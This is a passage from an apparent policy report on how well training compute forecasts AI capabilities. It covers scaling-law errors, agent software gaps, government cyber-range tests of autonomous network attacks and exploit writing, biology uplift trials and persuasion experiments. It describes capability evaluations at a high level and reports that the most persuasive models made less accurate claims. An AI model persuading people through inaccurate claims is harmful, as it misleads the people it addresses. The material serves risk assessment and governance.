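Some of this irregularity probably comes from using small models over a narrow range. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appear in a second study with different models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, whose models covered a small range of losses, but showed one over the wider range in the Gadre data. CommonsenseQA, however, changed direction in the Gadre data but had a clean trend in the second study, where the test offered more answer choices.

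The text used to measure loss matters too. Comparing models trained on different data requires a common validation text, which is kept out of training and used only to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues measured the models trained on C4 and RedPajama on two validation texts, one drawn from C4 and the other consisting of code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama models scored better than C4 models at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups scored the same at the same loss when it was measured on C4, but C4 models scored much better at the same loss when it was measured on code.

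Two rival states using a loss multiplier could therefore agree on an exact figure for relative efficiency and still misjudge which of them is stronger on a particular task, because they had measured loss on unsuitable text. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods of measuring and fitting may remove some of the difficulties, and they note that the two studies they used may share biases.

### Forecasts that start from the true loss

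*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of forecasting accuracy on 66 multiple-choice and similar tasks. One method used the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy and was given the target's true loss at every point of the forecast, just as the second state in the opening case is given its rival's exact loss. Its average error was 3.56 points, all of it from inferring the score from the loss.

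One study trained a neural network on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network takes the model's test scores during the first 20% of training and its probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, and forecasts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points, 44% lower than that of the method it was compared with, although the network wasn't given the later losses.

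Both errors look small partly because the scores varied little. Of the 66 tasks, 57 are MMLU subjects, on which small models don't differ much. The study's published results imply that always guessing each task's average score from the training data would have given an error of only about 4.1 points. The curve with the true loss reduced this error only slightly on MMLU, from 3.9 points to 3.6, but more on the other nine tasks, from 5.7 points to 3.6.

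Hu and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of the neural network's reduction in error to its more flexible method and the early test scores, and 10% to the losses on single tokens. Adding only the average loss to the scores gave no benefit. The second state has neither early scores nor token losses from its rival's run, so its position is closer to that of a forecaster using the S-shaped curve than one using the neural network.

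The curve was also less accurate on unfamiliar training recipes. Its errors on the Pythia models and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a different architecture, were about four times as large as on new runs of the recipes it had been fitted to. Knowing the loss of a rival's model is therefore less useful if the rival trains differently from the developers whose data the curve was fitted to.

The neural network also gives a range that should contain 80% of results, and 77.6% fell inside. But it correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task only 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

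### Models from many developers

Forecasts that compare models from different developers have larger errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts on 38 models and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups and forecast each later group from curves fitted to the groups before it.

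The researchers first adjusted the compute figures. If a developer had trained a small model on extra text, they replaced the model's FLOP with the least that would have reached the same loss under the Hoffmann formula. The adjusted figure is only a partial measure of effective compute, because it corrects for how the developer divided compute between model size and training text but not for better data, architecture or post-training.

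The researchers reported root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. When they fitted an S-shaped curve from adjusted compute to each benchmark, the error was 10.2 points. It was 6.8 points with a general capability score (the first principal component of the models' results on the other benchmarks), 8 points with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and 14.6 points with release date alone.

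If knowing the exact efficiency helped as much as testing the rival's model on five other benchmarks, the typical error would fall by a third, from 10.2 to 6.8 points. This estimate is crude because the capability score comes from a handful of benchmarks and the sample is small, but it suggests that much of the error is unrelated to efficiency.

The researchers ran a second test on frontier models only, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten on a benchmark. They forecast each model's score from its compute or release date, either directly or through one of the two measures of general ability. The errors are in points.

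| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general capability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasts used an intermediate measure, those based on release date had smaller errors than those based on compute, probably because release date also reflects improvements in training methods. The largest errors came from forecasts that started from compute and went through the Arena rating. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy because only a few models were on the frontier in each test, so the differences between neighbouring entries may mean little.

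### The same model with different software

The same study contains a difference between two agents that is larger than any error in that table, even though both use the same model and therefore the same training compute. An agent consists of a model and the software that gives it tools, returns the results of its commands, and determines when to stop. Pimpale and colleagues built deliberately simple agent software with two command shells and a file editor, and limited each attempt to 50 messages. With this software, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that people had checked. The best public software known to use the same model scored 62.2%.

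The 29-point gap is almost three times the typical error of the compute-based forecasts. Training compute and training efficiency were the same for both results. The better software gave the model more tools or more computation per task, and often included prompts written for this benchmark. Differences in software probably also explain the gap of about 8 points between Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for the original Kimi K2.5.

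A forecast of an agent's skill has to specify how much effort goes into elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show its full ability. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made a low set of forecasts using only their own simple software and a high set that also included the best public results.

| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
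| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), forecast for January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date when SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Date when Cybench would reach 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The gap between the two sets equaled almost two years of expected progress on software bugs, but only six months on Cybench. The researchers thought the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put much less effort into agent software for it. This is a reason for a government to be cautious, because the cyber results that were public in early 2025 may have been low for lack of effort, and a rival state would have a strong motive to make that effort.

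The forecasts had wide ranges even with the software held fixed. The 95% interval for the high Cybench forecast ran from April 2026 to April 2029. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, the central estimate for matching human experts was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

A public leaderboard can test only the high set of forecasts, because it records the scores of models running good software. Testing the low set would require running new models in the original simple software, with the same limit on messages. The researchers also warned that reasoning models, which had just appeared, might make both sets too low.

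Pimpale and colleagues predicted Arena ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings. They did not use training compute because developers no longer published FLOP figures for most frontier models.

### The errors side by side

Except where noted, the table compares each target's compute with the total compute of the models used to fit the forecast. Gadre's task errors are relative errors in the share of wrong answers. The other task errors are in percentage points of accuracy or success rate.

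| What the researchers forecast | Study | Target's compute relative to fitted models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: two models, web text | Gadre and colleagues | About 300 times | 0.7% relative |
| Average: 17 tasks, three training collections | Gadre and colleagues | About 20 times | 0.05% to 2.9% relative |
| Single tasks: four tasks, three training collections | Gadre and colleagues | About 20 times | 2% to 82% relative |
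| Single tasks: eight multiple-choice tests | Bhagia and colleagues | 31 and 75 times | About 4 points on average |
| Single task: school mathematics, ordinary curve | van Adrichem and colleagues | 10 times the largest fitted model | 12 points too low |
| Single tasks: 66 tests, with the true loss known | Hu and colleagues | Varied | 3.6 points on average |
| Single tasks: 66 tests, after seeing a fifth of the run | Hu and colleagues | Up to 5 times the part already seen | 2.0 points on average |
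| Single tasks: six benchmarks, from compute | Pimpale and colleagues | Later models, various sizes | 10.2 points (root mean square) |
| Single tasks: six benchmarks, from general capability | Pimpale and colleagues | Later models, various sizes | 6.8 points (root mean square) |

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also concludes in its literature review that forecasts of test performance have been much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

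### How far the tests apply to frontier systems

The declared run is about 1,300 times larger than the largest target in the single-recipe tests, which used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. However, the second state may not have to extrapolate that far. If its own developers had trained models with 10²⁶ FLOP, the declared run would be only five times larger than those. Its main problem would then be the difference between its developers' recipes and the rival's, and the Pimpale and Hu results suggest that such differences lead to large forecast errors.

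Several features of the tests make the errors look smaller than those a government should expect. Bhagia and colleagues dropped two tests because their scores were too noisy, and Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks that small models could partly do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another recent study that fitted accuracy directly to compute with two parameters, but only for tasks with scores above chance. Such restrictions can exclude threshold skills, which are worrying because earlier models couldn't do them.

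A small forecast error can also matter more than multiple-choice tests suggest. Scores on these tests range only from about chance to 100%, and a model that misses its forecast by 4 points is about as useful as predicted. In the 32-step attack from the last section, a 4-point error in the reliability of each step could be the difference between an attack that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

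Most of the controlled tests also stop at the end of pre-training. Gadre and colleagues leave open the effect of later training, which now produces much of a frontier model's skill. The *Prescriptive Scaling* review cites a 2024 study which found that post-training can make some models look more predictable than they are when developers train on the tasks used for testing. A rival's military model might not be trained on public benchmarks, in which case curves fitted to commercial models would predict its capabilities poorly.

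Other evidence suggests that the errors could shrink. Forecasts improve when they are fitted to more and larger models, and in the Gadre study a single extra model helped. Developers can probably forecast their own systems better than outside researchers can. Schaeffer and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its methods for building GPT-4 had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales". Van Adrichem's median error of 21 points for ordinary curves is too high as a general figure, because the researchers chose cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others didn't. Those cases are still the closest match to a skill that is about to appear.

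The direction of the errors matters to a government as much as their size, and several of the notable errors were underestimates. The ordinary curve underestimated the largest Delphi model, and the ladder method underestimated accuracy on both sets of ARC science questions. In Ruan's test on a random fifth of models, the forecasts for agent tasks were also somewhat low. The validation results include overestimates too, but a government would be taking a risk if it assumed such forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low.

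None of these studies forecast success on an agent task from training compute and then checked the result. The single-recipe tests start from training compute but use short questions, and the agent forecasts start from release dates. The typical errors of 4 to 10 points therefore come from an easier problem than the one in the opening case. They don't include the 29 points that better software added to one model's score, which the second state's figures for compute and efficiency wouldn't include either.

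## Cyber attack skills

Evaluators have tested how well successive models attack simulated networks, in enough detail to tell at least whether the skill arrived gradually or suddenly. Most of the results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### An attack in 32 steps

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with a survey of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can get in, and nobody defends the network or reacts to alarms.

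AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the April 2026 results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Each made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times. No model had finished before.

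Mythos Preview's higher average comes mostly from the three attempts in which it completed all 32 steps. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 on average, little further than Opus 4.6. If all the steps were equally hard, a model averaging 22 steps would stop after 13 or 14 on average when it failed, so the hard steps probably come later in the chain. Mythos Preview seems to have got through a difficult stretch in some attempts and not in others.

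AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, includes the systems that run physical equipment at an industrial site. Mythos Preview failed it in April, getting stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections. By May, AISI had a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

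Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and two equally able models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

Two ranges are also a small sample of networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to build more ranges automatically by linking single-flaw exercises into longer attacks. It covers 1,148 ranges with 287 distinct attack chains, and its tests found a substantial gap between breaking into the early machines and carrying an attack through several parts of a network. So the difference between partial and end-to-end success doesn't depend on AISI's two networks.

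### How quickly the time horizon doubled

AISI tracks progress over time with a different set of self-contained tasks, each testing one skill. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so the revision roughly doubled the one-year forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends.

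Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Starting from there, the horizon would reach about 42 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months, or 28 minutes if it doubled every 8 months. AISI later put the frontier horizon at roughly two hours under the same test conditions, nearly three times the faster forecast. This ratio is approximate because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on AISI's fitted line.

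AISI did not claim a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the tasks were too easy to show where either model would begin to fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Leaving out any single model from the earlier trend moved its 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

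The results depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. In its *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap to 50 million lifted the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate steepened by the same ratio, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

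Newer models gain more from extra tokens, and longer tasks require more. Across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed grew roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. A low token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those tasks are the most like a real attack. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

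Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A government that cared about one of those tasks would have seen a decline while the overall horizon doubled.

### How often the models wrote working exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what the attacker wants. Anthropic's own exploit tests show a much larger jump than AISI's average step counts do. In work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment as a fixed test.

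According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document that sets out its safety tests, each model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox and had five attempts from each group, 250 in total. A model received full credit for running its own code and half credit for partial control. The test used a stripped-down copy of part of the browser without its usual outer defences, so a success would not by itself have compromised a real user.

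The table compares the two models on tests by AISI and Anthropic. The partial and full rates for the Firefox test come from *Firefox 147*, which summarizes the test. In Anthropic's open-source test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 places where outside data enters a program, and Anthropic graded the resulting crashes on a five-level severity scale.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
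|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox, full success | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Open-source test, crashes at the two lowest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source test, crashes at the highest level | 0 | 10 |

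The change is modest on measures of partial or easier work and abrupt on the hardest outcomes. This only partly fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that strict scoring makes gradual progress look sudden. Giving credit for partial control in the Firefox test raises Opus 4.6's score from under 1% to 15%, but Mythos Preview is still far ahead.

The Firefox test also overstates how many separate skills Mythos Preview had learned. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from, so a model's score depended mostly on whether it could exploit those two. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across the two versions of the test, it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, did better without the two flaws, apparently because it had been trying and failing to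 exploit them.

On ExploitBench, a test with 41 environments, models gained the skill in stages. Anthropic found that every model it tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage. Anthropic calls a later stage "the next capability cliff". If skills come in stages like this, success on the early ones does little to predict when a model will reach the next one.

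Mythos Preview also did better than independent researchers had forecast. It solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, eight months before the date in Pimpale's high forecast for a score of 90%.

### General capability over the same months

Epoch AI's index of general capability had no similar jump. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the index's trend of 14.

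The Firefox result is hard to fit to that pace. On Epoch's S-shaped curve, with the slope of 0.2 from the earlier hypothetical benchmark, a rise from 0.8% to 72.4% takes 29 points, or about two years of progress at the trend rate. With a slope five times steeper, the rise would still take about five months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April.

However, Anthropic's index shows a general acceleration. Anthropic applied Epoch's method to its models using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysis places the change in trend. Anthropic warns that the trend line rests on few models, that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result, and that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview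 precisely.

Both indices can be right, because Epoch follows the best model from any developer and Anthropic follows only its own models. A large step by one company could therefore leave the industry's trend almost unchanged. In that case, part of the jump in cyber skills would come from a general jump in capability at Anthropic, and a forecaster with an accurate general score for Mythos Preview would have expected some of it.

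Software engineering is the skill most closely related to cyber attack. Time horizon estimates from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens that only to 4 months, but the same model far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. This suggests that cyber skill improved faster than software skill, although the two sets of tasks and models differ.

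### A harder network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network that simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike with AISI's earlier ranges, the designers did not deliberately include a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it, much sooner than AISI had expected.

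In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model in the published results had a success rate between those extremes, so we can't tell from success rates alone whether capability rose smoothly from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

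The two successful models still differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. End-to-end success alone would not show this improvement. With time and cost both down by more than 60%, an attacker could make many more attempts for the same money.

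Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. An error in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Automated defences were running, but no security team was there to respond, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. The model in the opening case must get into the network as well as reach the target, so neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones fully tests the threshold skill.

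Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and progress was still faster than it predicted. This is a serious warning for the second state, because AISI had tested many of the models directly, including earlier ones from the same developer, and knew exactly how it had built the network. A state with only a compute figure and a general efficiency multiplier would know much less.

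### From High to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cyber. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach the Critical level is to be able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. The Critical level is close to the threshold skill in the opening case.

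OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Three months later, AISI's Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating.

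The designations are useful evidence of how quickly a developer's judgement can change, but they are a poor measure of the skill itself. A developer can move a model up a level because it can no longer show that the model falls below that level, which depends on how hard the available tests are and how cautious the developer is. A skill that grew evenly through the whole period could also produce two sudden changes of designation. But for a treaty that attaches duties to these levels, the date of a designation may matter more than how the skill grew.

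### Why the record can't be plotted against compute

Developers have not published the training compute of these models, so people outside the companies can see jumps over time and between releases but cannot tell how much the models before and after a jump differ in compute.

Suppose that Mythos Preview used ten times as much training compute as Opus 4.6, and that the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. A model with five times the compute of Mythos Preview would then complete about 26 steps on average. If Mythos Preview used only twice as much compute as Opus 4.6, the same test results and assumption would give a forecast above 32 steps, the full length of the chain.

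More compute is the simplest explanation for the jumps. GPT-6 Astra was reportedly OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips, while ChinaTalk attributes the gains of GPT-5.6 over GPT-5.5 to post-training alone. A larger pre-training run could therefore explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. But the two models probably differ in many other ways, and a model's measured skill can improve without a new release, as it did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

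Developers may also have improved their training methods. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in its general index to specific advances by human researchers, and those advances would count as efficiency in the opening case. A state that knew Anthropic's efficiency exactly would have included them in its estimate, but it would still have needed to know how much they improved cyber skills in particular.

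Targeted training is a third possibility. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, which came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't verify this, and the line between targeted and general training is blurred, because a model that learns to find and fix bugs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. A rival's model offers some support for the claim. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims have pointed to GPT-5.5, which is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. One would expect two leading developers to reach similar skill at about the same time if general progress were enough, but also if both had bought similar hacking exercises to train on.

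Better elicitation can't explain the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, because both had the same token budget. Elicitation matters much more for the doubling times, which AISI changed substantially just by raising its token cap. It could also matter for older models. If Opus 4.6 finished The Last Ones with better agent software, it would have had the skill before anyone measured it, and part of the jump would come from better testing.

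A developer could separate these explanations by training smaller models with the same recipe as its newest one, testing them all on the same ranges with the same software and token budget, and publishing the compute used at each stage. Outsiders can't run this experiment. If reliability on every step improved steadily across the smaller models, compute would explain most of the rise. If the smaller models all failed at the same step and only the largest model passed it, the skill would appear abruptly with increasing compute, as well as over time. The developer could then measure the effect of targeted training by training two copies of one base model, one with security exercises and one without. Outsiders can do a weaker check by comparing Epoch's cyber index with its general index, since targeted training should raise the cyber index more.

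Open-weight models may provide the first public data points. Anyone can count their parameters, which makes their pre-training compute easier to estimate. AISI found in its 2025 tests that these models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, now cites a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. But some of those models will have learned from the outputs of closed ones, so their training compute will be less than the total compute used to produce the skill.

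## Biology, persuasion and autonomous work

Skills other than network attack could also trigger a rule. Governments and developers worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, persuade large numbers of people, or carry out long projects without supervision. Researchers have tested all three skills, though some tests measure the danger much more directly than others.

### Scores on hazardous biology

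Scores on a quiz about hazardous biology follow training compute closely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a general score, the first principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared the models' order with their order on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge. In biology, the rank correlation was 0.875 with general capability and 0.911 with raw training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models. (The published figures carry a minus sign because the researchers counted a low score as the safer result.)

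If we treat 0.911 as an ordinary correlation, compute alone explains 83% of the variation in scores, leaving a spread 41% as wide as the original. That is a strong result for a measure that ignores efficiency. But the largest models had well over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and the link would probably be much weaker among a few competing frontier models, as it is for general scores.

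Practical skill can also jump while knowledge scores closely track compute. Scores on the cybersecurity questions in the same set had a correlation of 0.857 with compute, but this did not predict the later jump in working exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Newer biology tests come closer to laboratory work. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes several of them. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can give practical help with virology experiments. The Human Pathogens Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge of the pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts. ProtocolQA consists of published laboratory procedures with planted errors that the model must find and correct.

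Leading models had outscored human experts on some of these tests by 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that the best reasoning model in the original virology study outscored 94% of expert virologists. Every model that OpenAI compared in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) beat the average human score of 40% on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions.

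The human score depends on the version of the test. Experts averaged 22.2% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and 21.1% on the text-only questions in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A treaty that set its threshold at "better than an expert" would need to specify the questions and the scoring. Reflection AI treats the virology test as a measure of knowledge, not of end-to-end misuse. On the pathogen test, its five best models scored within one point of each other, so the test barely distinguishes leading models, regardless of how much compute they used.

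### Help for novices

The danger in biology usually involves a person as well as a model, because someone has to do the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models help people with little experience of biology. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. All the tasks were on a computer, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

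On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%, while novices without models scored 5.1%. Across all tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was closer to three and a half times as high.

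The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, and novices using them scored 25%. A model's own score can therefore overstate what an untrained person will get from it. The written tests had only ten participants, who each alternated between working with and without models.

Laboratory results were much less clear. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices with ordinary internet access to work with or without models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no procedures, and had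 to choose their own materials.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate decrease in success, no effect and a large increase. Participants with AI models also had higher completion rates than those without at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Counting only finished workflows would have missed this difference,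 just as counting only complete network attacks misses partial progress.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it found. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless. It does show that informed people can overestimate the practical effect of a model whose benchmark scores they already know.

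The participants' records suggest why the help was limited. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows cell handling more clearly than text does. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

The trial is limited evidence about a rival state. Its models date from mid-2025, and a weapons programme would employ trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. On the other hand, the researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, supplied the laboratory and materials, and let participants do the tasks separately.

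No one has repeated the trial with models of different sizes, so nobody knows how practical help changes with compute. Measuring this would be expensive. If a tenfold increase in compute raised the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In biology, a forecaster can therefore predict the quiz score fairly well from compute, but has almost no basis for predicting the laboratory outcome.

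### Persuasion and compute

Persuasion is easier to test directly, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A model's persuasive effect was the difference in average agreement, in points, between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

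To measure the effect of scale alone, the researchers gave the same basic post-training to open-weight models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The models' training compute ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 5,000, which corresponds to a gain of about 7 points. Across all models, including commercial ones, the gain was 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

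The trend nearly disappeared among models that their developers had post-trained. Their persuasive effect rose by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The compute figures in the table are outside estimates, and the GPT-4.5 figure relies on comments by industry insiders.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.62 points |
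| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 (from xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.05 points |

Grok-3 is almost the size of the declared run, so it gives a rough idea of how well the second state might do. A forecaster who started from GPT-4o's score and added 1.59 points per tenfold increase would have predicted 10.3 points for Grok-3 using the August version of GPT-4o and 13.5 using the March version. These forecasts are 1.3 and 4.4 points too high, and both errors are large compared with the 1.7-point gain the forecaster is trying to predict.

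The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. On the fitted line, a gain of that size would take about 160 times more training compute. An efficiency multiplier measured on loss would not include this gain.

Changes that needed much less compute also had large effects. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, similar to the August version of GPT-4o, which had used about 50 times as much training compute. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, more than the gain from ten times the compute.

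Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models made the most checkable claims in a conversation. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. The models and prompts that persuaded best tended to be less accurate.

### Models against expert persuaders

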